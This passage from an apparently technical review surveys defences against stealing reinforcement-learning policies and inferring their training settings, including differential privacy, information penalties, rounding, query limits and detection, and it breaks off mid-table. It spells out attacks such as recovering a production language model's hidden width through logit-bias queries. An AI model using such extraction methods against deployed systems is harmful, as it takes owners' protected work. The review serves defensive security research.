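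Chen and colleagues studied watermarks, which are prescribed actions in five artificial states that an owner trains into a policy to recognise stolen copies. Copies made by imitation earned the same reward as the original in normal play but didn't reproduce the prescribed actions. Distillation on ordinary play could likewise erase a teacher's responses to strange inputs, including some that an attack like Du and colleagues' HyperInfer might generate, but it wouldn't erase clues that appear in ordinary play.

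Rusu and colleagues measured how well distilled policies score, but not what they reveal about training, so it isn't known how much of a training configuration can still be inferred after distillation. An owner could find out by distilling every shadow model in the audit and training the classifier on the students.

### An extra layer and an old classifier

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether changing the network or settings defends against configuration inference. They trained new CartPole policies with altered settings and gave them to the recurrent classifier, which had learned to recognise the five algorithms only from policies with default settings.

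| Algorithm | Default | Learning rate +50% | Learning rate −20% | Twice the training steps | One more layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99% | 98% | 91% | 83% | 65% |
| DQN | 95% | 80% | 72% | 88% | 96% |
| A2C | 82% | 73% | 86% | 71% | 72% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 86% | 91% | 87% | 66% |
| ACER | 54% | 58% | 52% | 71% | 59% |
| Average | 82.4% | 79% | 78.4% | 80% | 71.6% |

Changing the learning rate or the length of training barely affected the average accuracy. Adding a layer lowered it by almost 11 percentage points, mostly because PPO and ACKTR became harder to recognise. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 71.6% still implies a leak of at least 0.89 bits, compared with 1.30 bits for the default policies.

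The extra layer probably does not explain the whole drop. The classifier had already trained on other sequences from the default policies it was tested on, but all the altered policies were new to it. This difference alone might explain why the three other alterations lowered the average by two to four points. A fair comparison would also need to test the classifier on newly trained policies with the default settings.

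The default DQN network has one hidden layer, while the default networks for the other algorithms have two. The DQN row shows that the classifier still identified 96% of DQN policies when their networks had a second layer, so it must be detecting something other than the layer count.

These results don't show that an extra layer protects a policy against a prepared attacker. The classifier's training data included no PPO policies with three hidden layers, and adding some might restore its accuracy. An attacker who suspects such a change can train more shadow models with various numbers of layers, label them by algorithm and retrain the classifier on them. Chen and colleagues didn't try this. They also don't report how well the altered policies performed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra layer reduced performance, if at all.

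### Keeping the algorithm secret

Chen and colleagues suggest defending a policy by training it with a new, secret algorithm unlike any in the attacker's list. They argue that the attacker then couldn't imitate the policy accurately, but they leave the idea for future work.

Keeping the algorithm secret gives some protection against configuration inference. The attacker's classifier can't identify an algorithm that isn't among its candidates, and without the code the attacker can't train shadow models to add it. However, this hides only the algorithm. An observer could still estimate the discount factor from the agent's behaviour at the fork, because that reasoning only assumes that the agent maximises its return.

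Keeping the algorithm secret looks weaker as a defence against copying. Chen and colleagues' copies rarely reached high rewards when the attacker assumed the wrong algorithm, but their method depends on the attacker assuming one. Rusu and colleagues trained student networks without Q-learning, the algorithm their teachers had used. Students that learned only from the teacher's best action reached between 78% and 148% of its score on the four games. They needed millions of recorded decisions, so a secret algorithm may still slow down an attacker with little data.

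If an employee, a patent or a leaked file reveals the secret algorithm, every policy trained with it loses this protection, because the attacker can then train shadow models as usual. An owner should therefore include the algorithm among the candidates in the audit. The algorithm also has to perform about as well as PPO or DQN, which many people have spent years tuning, and any shortfall in return counts as a performance loss from the defence.

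### What differential privacy protects

*New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lei, Ye and colleagues, names differential privacy as one of the main defences for reinforcement learning, alongside encryption. It groups privacy problems by whether they concern the state, action, environment or reward. The algorithm and its hyper-parameters aren't among these categories, and differential privacy as usually applied doesn't protect them either.

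The definition concerns a randomised procedure M, such as a training run. Let d and d′ be neighbouring inputs, which means that they differ by one protected change. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget. A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely with d′ as with d, so it can't help much in telling them apart. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. The third column below gives the highest confidence an observer can reach after seeing the output, if δ is zero and the observer initially thought d and d′ equally likely. The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise that Prakash and colleagues used for their DQN and PPO agents.

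| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 94,229 |
| 0.105 | 1.11 | 52.6% | 150 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 55.0% | 22.75 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 5.38 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 1.0 |

A budget of 10 therefore promises almost nothing, and below about 0.105 a slightly better promise requires hundreds of times more noise.

The noise can enter at several points. In value iteration, which computes the value of every state on a known map, Prakash and colleagues added it to each update:

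V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a) + γV(s′)] + noise,

where P is the probability of moving from s to s′. For neural networks, the usual method works on the gradients. The training program shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single example can have a large effect, adds up the gradients and adds random noise to the sum before changing the weights. In DQN, this affects the network that estimates Q-values. In PPO, Prakash and colleagues used it only for the network that chooses actions, because earlier work had found that this performs better than adding noise to both networks. A further method for DQN repeatedly adds a random function to the Q-values during training.

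All this noise is added before deployment. The deployed policy chooses its actions without using the protected data again, so by the data-processing inequality the actions keep whatever guarantee the training had.

The protected data might be one person's medical record, one recorded step or a small change in the reward function. The learning rate, architecture and discount factor belong to the procedure M, which is the same on both sides of the inequality. Prakash and colleagues could therefore publish their learning rate (0.15), batch size (50) and discount factor (0.99) without weakening any guarantee. Even a program that ignored its data and encoded its learning rate in a pattern of left and right moves would satisfy the definition with ε and δ at zero.

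Differentially private training may still make other training settings harder to infer, because noise in the weights makes policies trained with the same settings differ more. But the amount of noise is itself a training setting, and observers can notice it if it makes the policy perform poorly.

An owner could also treat the configuration as the protected data and require the inequality to hold between any two configurations. This would hide the configuration by definition, and the fork shows roughly how much performance would be lost. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, patient and impatient agents may each take their preferred branch at most 73% of the time, if the rule treats both alike. An agent with γ at 0.99 then loses 0.22 of the 1.83 that waiting is worth, or 12%. At ε = 0.1 it loses more than a fifth. The values of ε also add up over repeated choices. After twenty visits at ε = 0.1 the total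 is 2, and an observer who was initially 50% confident of the configuration could become 88% confident.

### Reconstructing the reward from private policies

Prakash and colleagues' experiment on reward reconstruction, introduced in the first section, shows how hard it is to interpret a privacy budget. The researchers used maps from FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Half the maps had 25 squares and half had 100. The researchers tested budgets from 0.1 to 10 and repeated each experiment ten times.

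The attacker looked for a reward function under which the policy would outperform its alternatives by a wide margin. Many reward functions fit, so the attacker preferred one with small values. Prakash and colleagues then rescaled the original and reconstructed rewards and measured the error in four ways, including the number of squares where the sign was wrong. By all four measures, the errors for policies trained with noise were similar to those for policies trained without it, whatever the budget.

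Prakash and colleagues conclude that privacy in the policy doesn't carry over to the reward, but their attack results may not show this. They define two reward functions as neighbours if the distance between them, √Σₛ(r(s) − r′(s))², is at most 1. Changing the reward by one point in all 25 squares gives a distance of 5, or five neighbouring steps, so the ratio in the definition rises to e^(5ε), which is only 1.65 when ε is 0.1. If the guarantee held, even a perfect attacker who started at 50% could become only about 62% sure which of the two reward functions was the true one. If an attack does equally well at this budget and without noise, either the guarantee didn't really cover the reward function or the attack learned little from the policies even without noise.

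For DQN and PPO, the researchers assumed that a change in the reward shifts the gradient sum by at most 1. That is reasonable for one record in an ordinary dataset, but the reward of a square affects every recorded step onto it. The guarantee for the whole reward function may therefore be much weaker than the stated ε implies.

The noise levels suggest the attack was also weak. Each DQN or PPO update used five groups of examples, so if the limit on each group's gradient was 1, their sum can't have been longer than 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 94,229 is far larger than that, so the resulting policy should contain almost no information about the reward. A reconstruction from such a policy is close to a guess, and reconstructions from policies trained without noise were about as accurate.

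The results of the repeated runs are also suspiciously similar. In the cases that Prakash and colleagues plotted, the reconstructed reward of a square had a variance of around 10⁻¹⁹ between runs, although each run should have had different noise. They state that they fixed the random seed, so the runs may have repeated the same noise. Alternatively, the attack may have reconstructed practically the same rewards from different policies.

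On some maps the value-iteration reconstructions looked right, with a bar of obstacles or the most rewarding blocks clearly visible, so the attack must have been of some use. The experiment is weak evidence about how much private policies reveal, but it shows that an owner can't take a small ε as proof that the reward is hidden without also testing the attack on policies that contain no information.

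The choice of algorithm affected reconstruction error more than the budget did. At similar returns, errors were largest for DQN, smaller for PPO and smallest for value iteration. This may be because the attack assumes an optimal policy, and value iteration without noise comes closest to one.

It is also unclear how much the noise reduces the return, because Prakash and colleagues plot the returns without tabulating them, and in their discussion they compare the methods with one another, not with their noiseless versions. Almost all the methods performed about equally well, except DQN with random functions added to its Q-values, which earned much less. That method's reconstruction error was exactly the same at every budget, so tightening the budget did not protect the reward any better.

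### Penalising informative actions

Noise makes the actions less predictable and, as a side effect, reduces the information in them. An owner can also make secrecy part of the training objective, so that the agent learns to earn rewards in ways that reveal little.

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, did this for a secret in the agent's current situation, such as its user's location. They didn't try to hide the training configuration. If uₜ is the secret at step t and aₜ the action, the agent maximises

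expected reward − Σₜ λₜ I(aₜ; uₜ),

where λₜ sets how much reward the agent should give up for secrecy. To estimate the mutual information, training alternates between two networks. One learns to guess the secret from the action. The policy then learns to earn rewards while making those guesses less successful. It also gets credit for earlier actions that make later ones less revealing, and for this step the method needs a model of the environment.

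In the first test, an assistant connects to websites for a user who has one of four internet addresses. It acts ten times per episode. The server that matches the user's address is the fastest, but using it reveals the address. Connecting to any other server earns a reward of 0.5. The assistant can also use one step, which earns no reward, to join a private network. From then on, connecting to any server earns 0.9.

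Without the penalty, the assistant always used the matching server, and its actions revealed 1.99 of the 2 bits needed to identify the address. With the penalty, it activated the private network first and then always used the same server. This reduced the leak to 0.007 bits and earned 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 points, the most that any policy can earn here without revealing the address. The matching server gives a reward of more than 0.9, so the assistant earns more than 9 points per episode without the penalty. Hiding the address therefore reduced the reward by at least 10%.

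In the same task, Cundy and Ermon compared their method with differentially private Q-learning, which protects the reward function and wasn't designed for this secret:

| Training method | Information about the address in each action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information penalty | 0.006 bits | 8.10 |
| Differentially private Q-learning, highest noise tested | 0.16 bits | 7.5 |

The noisy agent leaked more and earned less reward. This difference depends on the task, because the agent can easily make the secret irrelevant in this one. Where it can't, it has to act worse to keep the secret. In a second test, the agent pushed a particle back towards a centre point while random forces disturbed it, and the particle's position along one axis was secret. The private policy had to let the particle drift further along that axis, so it earned less reward.

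This test also exposed a weakness of the method. The leak fell to zero when measured with the guessing network, which modelled the secret as a bell curve, but a more flexible estimate showed that the leak grew again later in the episode. The policy had learned to defeat that particular network, so an owner who trains this way has to test the result with a different, stronger classifier.

Cundy and Ermon's main method protects against an observer who sees one action and no states, but that isn't enough against someone who records whole episodes. Suppose an agent moves left or right at random, then repeats the move if its secret is 1 and reverses it if the secret is 0. Each action alone is random, but the two together reveal the secret. For observers who record whole episodes, they also give a penalty that covers the entire episode and doesn't require a model of the environment.

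Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, assume an observer who sees both states and actions, which is closer to the situation of someone inferring a configuration. Their agent has a goal that changes from episode to episode, and an opponent tries to work it out. Training penalises the information that actions give about the goal,

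I(A; G | S) = average of KL[π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s)],

where π_g is the policy for goal g and π₀ is the average policy over all goals. The KL divergence measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The agent therefore loses points whenever it acts differently from how it would act on average. In two simple games, opponents of agents trained to hide their goals earned less reward. Strouse and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Tsitsiklis and Xu, who proved for a simplified setting that an agent has to take longer to reach its goal if it wants to make the goal harder to predict.

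The same penalty could hide a configuration if the owner replaced the goals with plausible configurations. The owner would train shadow policies with each configuration, average their action probabilities, and penalise the deployed policy for departing from the average. Neither paper tried this. The penalty would have to be strict because, if each action depends only on the current state, a whole recording can reveal as much about the configuration as the sum of what its steps reveal. A leak of 0.01 bits per step could add up to 2 bits over a 200-step CartPole episode, out of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five algorithms.

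How much return the agent would lose this way depends on why the configuration is secret. If many configurations produce equally good policies with different habits, acting like the average may lose little return, at least where a mixture of those habits still works. If the secret configuration is valuable because it produces better decisions than the others, the penalty discourages exactly those decisions, and the agent would have to give up some of that advantage.

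## Restricting outputs and monitoring queries

An owner can also leave the policy and its actions unchanged and instead limit which numbers accompany each action, how precise those numbers are, how many queries users can make and which states they can submit. If users still get the same actions in the same states, the return doesn't change. But they may lose other outputs they relied on, such as a confidence score, and a filter that mistakenly blocks an ordinary request lowers the return.

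Most of the evidence on these defences comes from language models and from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Much of it concerns configuration inference, whereas most of the evidence on the other defences concerns copying.

### Returning only the action

Withholding the action probabilities removes the strongest form of black-box access. The policy picks its action from these probabilities, so by the data-processing inequality a single action can't reveal more about the configuration than the probabilities would. But honest users can no longer tell a confident decision from an uncertain one, which matters if they want to pass doubtful cases to a person.

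In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) measured how much this restriction hides in a supervised task, recognising handwritten digits. They trained 10,000 networks with different architectures, optimisation settings and training data. After they discarded the inaccurate ones and added ensembles of networks that differed only in their seeds, they had 11,282 models. In the supervised counterpart of a shadow-model audit, they then trained a second network on 5,000 of these models to predict twelve attributes of a model from its answers to 100 images, and tested it on 1,000 others.

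| Attribute | Blind guess | Likeliest digit only | Ranking of all digits | All probabilities | Likeliest digit, one crafted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 33.3% | 35.3% | 47.0% | 50.4% | 37.0% |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 45.7% |
| Dropout used or not | 50.0% | 56.9% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 77.0% |
| Max-pooling (a layer that shrinks the image) used or not | 50.0% | 58.8% | 90.8% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
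| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 39.5% | 69.7% | 73.4% | 52.7% |

With ordinary images, returning only the most likely digit cut the attacker's advantage over random guessing from 38.5 percentage points to 4.6. Hiding the probabilities but keeping the ranking gave very little protection. Oh and colleagues argue that accurate classifiers nearly all agree on the most likely digit, so they can differ only in how they rank the others. Even the least likely digit revealed more than the most likely one, giving the attacker an average accuracy of 54.4%. An interface that lists a policy's second-best action may therefore leak much more than one that returns only the best.

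The last column shows how an attacker can get around the restriction. Oh and colleagues searched for an image that networks with max-pooling would label "1" and networks without it "0". A network's answer to this one image revealed whether it used max-pooling 94.8% of the time, though the image did not look like a digit. The attacker needs a separate image for each attribute, so achieving the average accuracy of 52.7% across all twelve attributes takes twelve queries.

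Returning only the action probably protects a policy less well than it protects a digit classifier, because good policies can act differently in the same state, whereas a digit has one right answer. Chen and colleagues' classifier for recognising training algorithms reached 82.4% on CartPole from actions alone, so withholding the probabilities wouldn't have affected it.

If a policy picks its actions at random, an attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities by querying the same state many times. At the fork from the first section, estimating the 0.70 probability of waiting with a standard error of 0.01 takes 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 2,100 queries. The owner can store the first answer for each state and repeat it, but the attacker can then change the state slightly to get new answers.

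### Rounding the numbers

Where customers need probabilities, the owner can round them, though customers lose some precision. At the fork, the exact probability for γ = 0.99 is 0.696. An attacker who sees it rounded to two decimals can infer that γ is between about 0.990 and 0.993. An attacker who sees it rounded to one decimal can infer only that γ is above about 0.977.

An attacker who can change the delay before the larger reward can recover the precision lost to rounding. With γ at 0.99, the rounded probability is 0.7 for delays of up to 21 steps and 0.6 at 22 steps. From this change, the attacker can infer that γ is between 0.9900 and 0.9904, a narrower range than the single two-decimal answer gave.

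Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, tested rounding directly against configuration inference, again in supervised learning. They rounded a model's learned weights rather than its outputs, for services that let customers download the weights. Their target was the hyper-parameter λ in training objectives of the form

loss + λ × penalty on large weights.

Training stops near a minimum, where the gradient of the objective is zero. If b is the gradient of the loss and a the gradient of the penalty, then b + λa = 0. There is one such equation for every weight and only one unknown, so the attacker takes the λ that fits them all best,

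λ̂ = −(aᵀb) / (aᵀa).

In a model with a single weight w that predicts y as wx and has the penalty w², this becomes λ̂ = (Σxy − wΣx²) / w. Suppose Σxy is 9, Σx² is 10 and λ is 1. Training then gives w = 9/11, or about 0.818, from which the attacker recovers λ exactly. If the service rounds w to 0.82, the estimate is 0.98, and if it rounds w to 0.8, the estimate is 1.25. Rounding to 0.8 therefore changes the model's predictions by about 2% but makes the estimate of λ 25% too high.

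On real datasets, rounding the weights to one decimal changed every model's prediction error or accuracy by less than 2%, but the protection depended on the type of penalty. For ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, rounding multiplied the attacker's error by about 10¹¹ on one dataset, though that error had been almost zero before. For LASSO, which penalises absolute values, the attacker's estimate stayed within about 0.1% of the true λ.

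Wang and Gong also showed that an attacker often needs only a rough estimate of λ. Choosing λ is the expensive part of training, so a customer can have the service choose it on a small sample, infer the value, and then pay only for ordinary training on the full data. On Amazon's machine-learning service, this cost $0.16 instead of $1.02 and lowered accuracy by 0.92%. Amazon didn't disclose the weights, so Wang and Gong first worked them out from the model's answers to 200 queries. In a simulation of a service that rounded its weights to one decimal, the attack still matched the normal accuracy to within about 0.1% with a sixth of the computation. Rounding did little to stop the attack because small errors in λ hardly affect the trained model.

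This attack doesn't transfer easily to reinforcement learning. The attacker has to know the training data, which a policy usually generates itself, and must have the weights or be able to reconstruct them. An owner who ships a policy inside a device might still consider rounding its weights, but these results don't show how much that would hide.

### Recovering a network's width through its interface

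In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered an architecture setting, the hidden dimension h, from commercial models that outsiders could only query. The hidden dimension is the number of values the network passes to its last layer. It measures the network's width and often correlates with its total size. The attack uses only the shape of the last layer, so it should work however the model was trained.

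For each prompt, the model computes a list g of h numbers. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W g.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension h. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimensions of the open LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W, so once an attacker has h independent lists, any further list is a combination of them. If h were 2, for example, two independent lists would be enough to build all the others. To find h, the attacker collects lists from random prompts and counts how many are independent.

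Computers store the scores with limited precision, so a later list never exactly matches a combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of the collected scores, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop. For five of six open models, the position of the drop gave the published dimension to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

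No commercial interface that they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. This was enough to reconstruct the full list. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which brings them into the top five beside the normal favourite R. If z is a token's original score and y the reported log-probability, then for each boosted token i

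z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B,

because the term that makes the probabilities sum to one is the same for both tokens and cancels. Repeating this four tokens at a time gives every score relative to R.

The attack found a width of 1,024 for OpenAI's older model ada, using queries that cost $1, and 2,048 for babbage, using queries that cost $2. It also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the results were correct but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths.

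They then worked out what an attacker could still do with a more restricted interface that keeps the bias feature:

| What the interface returns | Queries per score | Precision of the recovered score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| The chosen token only | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

The last row is the language-model equivalent of returning only the action. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker raises one token's bias until it overtakes the top-scoring token. The added bias then equals the gap between their original scores. An attacker can recover γ at the fork in the same way, by finding the delay at which the agent stops waiting. An interface that returns only actions can therefore still expose the numbers behind them if users can adjust the input in small steps.

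### What the providers changed and what users lost

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper suggests. The simplest is to remove the bias feature, but some developers used it to confine a model's output to permitted words or to imitate the effect of further training. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens also stops the attack and keeps some of this functionality.

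A provider can also keep both features but refuse queries that combine them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs ten times as much without the combination. Blocking it would raise the cost of finding the width of the cheaper GPT-3.5 model from $200 to about $2,000, which a competitor could still easily afford.

Adding enough noise to the scores would also hinder the attack, but it would make the scores less useful to everyone. The errors from storing weights at low precision are too small to hinder the attack. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 8 and then 4 bits instead of 16, and recovered the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

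Of the defences Carlini and colleagues suggest, the one that affects users least is to make the model appear to have more dimensions than it does. The owner adds columns to W at right angles to the existing ones and feeds them random numbers, which are small enough to leave the predictions practically unchanged but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. This is one of the few defences that anyone has tested against configuration inference itself, although the attack in that test was not adapted to it. If the random numbers change with every query, an attacker could send the same prompt many times and average the responses to remove them.

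### Limiting the number of queries

Limiting queries reduces how much behaviour an attacker sees without changing any answer. A reply that names one of m actions carries at most log₂ m bits, so k replies carry at most k log₂ m bits. CartPole has two actions, so each reply carries at most one bit, and identifying one of five equally likely algorithms takes 2.32 bits. By this bound alone, an owner would have to stop after two replies to guarantee that an attacker cannot identify the algorithm with certainty.

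Real attackers need more queries than that, but often fewer than a paying customer uses. Oh and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers gained little beyond about 500 queries. Chen and colleagues' classifier used 200 actions, and Behzadan and Hsu copied a CartPole policy from 5,000 observations, the equivalent of ten full episodes. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second reaches 200 in ten seconds and 5,000 in just over four minutes, so any query limit low enough to stop these attacks would also stop the robot from working.

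Query limits work better against attacks that need far more data than normal use, so they are more useful against copying a large policy than against inferring a training setting. The students that Rusu and colleagues trained on Atari games needed 27 million decisions, which would take more than two weeks to collect at 20 a second. Carlini and colleagues' attack used up to two million queries even on the smallest model.

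Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of bias queries per prompt, a defence specific to their own attack. If each query reveals five scores, a provider that allows T queries per prompt exposes at most 5T scores, and the attacker can't recognise a hidden dimension larger than that. But the limit would itself reveal the true dimension if the provider derived T from it. The provider would also have to keep a record of every user's queries and, because an attacker can open many accounts, pool the records of all its customers, which Carlini and colleagues consider a serious privacy risk.

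### Refusing implausible states

An owner can have the interface reject states that wouldn't occur in normal use. Rejecting them removes much of the attacker's freedom to choose states, but the attacker can still watch the policy act. This defence should hinder attacks like Du and colleagues' HyperInfer if the states those attacks generate look unnatural, but nobody has tested whether they do.

Oh and colleagues' results suggest that refusing crafted queries works best when the output probabilities are also hidden. When their attacker saw full output scores, average accuracy was 80.1% with 100 crafted images and 73.4% with 100 ordinary ones, so refusing the crafted images would have made little difference. When the attacker saw only the most likely digit, accuracy was 52.7% with a single crafted image per attribute and 39.5%, barely better than guessing, with ordinary images. They note that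 crafted inputs are easier to detect, but they also expect that a well-chosen set of natural images would make a strong attack, and a filter would let those through.

Wrong refusals harm honest users. If the filter wrongly refuses one ordinary state in a thousand, independently at each step, an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one refusal. The wrongly refused states will tend to be unusual ones, such as a road in a snowstorm or a reading from a damaged sensor, where the customer may need an answer most. If the agent has to stop whenever the policy refuses, it could easily lose more return than it would from CRoP's randomisation.

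A refusal also gives the attacker information. *Stealthy Imitation* (2024) presents a policy-extraction attack for someone who can query the policy but has neither its environment nor any idea of the range of its inputs. The attack relies on the finding that a policy is harder to imitate on the states it normally meets than on others. This is plausible, because a controller makes fine distinctions in its normal range and may push a motor to its limit everywhere else. The attacker can therefore use the difficulty of imitation to estimate where the normal states are. The method fits a reward model that guides the queries towards those states, and it outperformed earlier attacks that also worked without data from the environment.

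An interface that rejects implausible states would make this search easier, because the attacker learns from each rejection which side of the boundary a state is on. The owner could instead answer such states with actions that are as hard to imitate as the policy's real actions, so that the attacker can't use the difficulty of imitation to identify implausible states. But if a real but unusual state gets one of these answers, the customer's agent will act on it, which is worse than a refusal.

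*Stealthy Imitation* also proposes a countermeasure and reports that it significantly weakens the attack, but the abstract gives no figures for the protection or for how much return the policy loses. The result applies only to copying a policy. Attackers who already have a simulator of the task, as they did in most of the other experiments, don't need to search for the input range.

### Detecting suspicious use

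Instead of restricting everyone, the owner can record queries and look for users who behave like attackers. How well this can work depends on how much an attacker's queries differ from a customer's. Let P be the distribution of query records from customers and Q the distribution from attackers. For any detector,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of records. If attackers query exactly as customers do, the distance is zero, and a detector that catches 90% of the attackers also accuses 90% of the customers.

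Chen and colleagues argue that query analysis can't stop their attack because it uses only normal states. They still suggest, as an idea for future work, that imitation learning may produce a recognisable pattern of queries. An attacker who repeatedly returns to the policy for more data could produce such a pattern, but one who records a few normal episodes and does the rest offline is unlikely to.

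Attackers often make no queries for a defender to analyse. Behzadan and Hsu's attacker copies a policy from passive observation, and someone filming a delivery robot leaves no trace in its owner's records. Hiding the robot's control signals from onlookers doesn't help much either. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who sees only the sequence of states and trains a network to predict the next one. In Breakout, the paddle's movement between screens shows which action the policy took, so the network learns something about the policy without receiving any actions, although anything else that moves in the scene adds noise.

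Detection is more likely to work against attackers who need strange inputs or enormous numbers of queries. The attack on OpenAI's models, for example, went through a whole vocabulary four tokens at a time, which hardly resembles normal customer use. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade the detectors proposed against earlier model-stealing attacks, and say better ones are needed.

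Even a good detector can flag more customers than attackers when attackers are rare. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, and the detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of customers. Among 100,000 users, it flags 90 attackers and 999 customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. Closing all the flagged accounts would shut out about eleven customers for each attacker removed.

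A milder response is to apply a defence that reduces performance only to flagged accounts. In Allouah and colleagues' tests on school maths problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by five percentage points. If only 1% of honest customers receive the altered answers, the average loss across all honest customers is 0.05 points, though it falls entirely on that 1%. The attacker gets unaltered answers until the detector reacts, and can delay detection by spreading the queries over many accounts. Detection will probably come too late to prevent configuration inference, which may need only a few hundred actions.

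### Watermarks as evidence after a theft

A watermark is a set of prescribed actions in secret states. It is meant to help the owner prove that a policy was copied, by submitting those states to the suspected copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. Honest users lose nothing as long as the secret states never occur in normal use.

Chen and colleagues tested the watermark on CartPole with five secret states. During training, a policy earned 1 point for taking the prescribed action in one of these states, while any other action lost it a point and ended the episode. DQN policies followed the prescribed sequence more reliably than A2C and PPO policies because DQN doesn't choose actions at random. The extracted copies didn't carry the watermark, presumably because an imitator who learns only from normal play never sees the secret states.

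Even matching responses to all five states would have been weak evidence, because CartPole has only two actions and a policy that chose at random in those states would match all five one time in 32. With twenty states, the chance would fall to about one in a million. A thief can also block the test by refusing to respond to implausible states, as an owner might do against an attacker.

A watermark can survive imitation only if the owner places it in states that occur in normal play. The prescribed actions then affect customers, and the owner can avoid a loss of return only by choosing states where two actions are almost equally good. Such a watermark would still not protect against configuration inference, because an attacker who has learned the discount factor or the learning rate can use that value to train a new policy that contains no copied behaviour.

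## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who notices a defence can change the attack. Chen and colleagues, for example, added a layer to CartPole policies but didn't retrain their classifier, so their test is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a prepared attacker. In a fair test, the attacker knows everything about the defence except any secret keys and the random numbers it draws while running. This assumption is reasonable because researchers publish most defences, and some attacks can identify the one in use from the outputs.

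### A test protocol

An owner who already has shadow models from an audit can test a defence as follows:

1. Write down the secret, the values an attacker would consider and the base rate, before looking at any results.
2. Apply the defence to every shadow model, with new keys and random numbers for each one. If the defence changes the training, train new shadow models with it.
3. Train a new classifier on the defended behaviour, and keep some whole models back for testing.
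4. Give the attacker more access in stages: more episodes, then repeated queries in one state, then states of the attacker's choice. Train a new classifier at each stage.
5. Pick the most accurate attack on one group of held-back models, and measure its accuracy on another group.
6. Measure the return of the same defended policies, and report it next to the accuracy, each with an interval over training seeds.
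7. Replace the defence with plain random actions, set the noise so that it loses the same return, and repeat steps 2 to 6.

Choosing the secret before testing stops the owner from picking whichever setting happened to become harder to infer. If a defence did nothing and the owner tested 20 settings at the usual 5% significance level, about one would seem protected by chance. The two groups of models in step 5 prevent the opposite error, overstating the attack, because the best of several attacks on one group scores well partly by chance.

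Defended actions may look random but still contain a pattern that a new classifier could find. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they compared ten defences against language-model copying in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* In their adaptive test, the attacker paraphrases the protected answers, or translates them into French and back, and then trains a fresh copy on the result. Rewriting might remove a hidden mark but also make the text worse for training. The text alone wouldn't show this, so they measure the copy. They also found that a defence's effectiveness varies between attacks, which is a reason to test against several.

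As in the audit, each trained policy should count as one observation when calculating the intervals in step 6. With ten seeds, the 95% interval is the mean ± 2.26 s/√10, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. If a defence lowers return by 4 points on average and s is 3 points, the interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.1. If the defence only alters the actions, the owner should run each trained network with and without it and use the difference, so that variation between seeds adds less noise to the comparison.

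Any defence can look strong if it ruins the policy, so step 7 compares defences at equal loss of performance. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical framework for model stealing, likewise compares defences only at equal loss of usefulness. If plain noise hides the secret equally well for the same return, the more elaborate defence isn't worth its complexity.

### Repeating a query until the noise averages out

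Suppose a policy has two actions, and a defence plays the policy's own action with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, drawing afresh each time. An attacker who queries the same state n times, with n odd, and takes the majority is right with probability

Σₖ C(n, k) 0.7ᵏ 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. For 11 queries, this is 0.92.

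| Queries in one state | Own action played 70% of the time | 55% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
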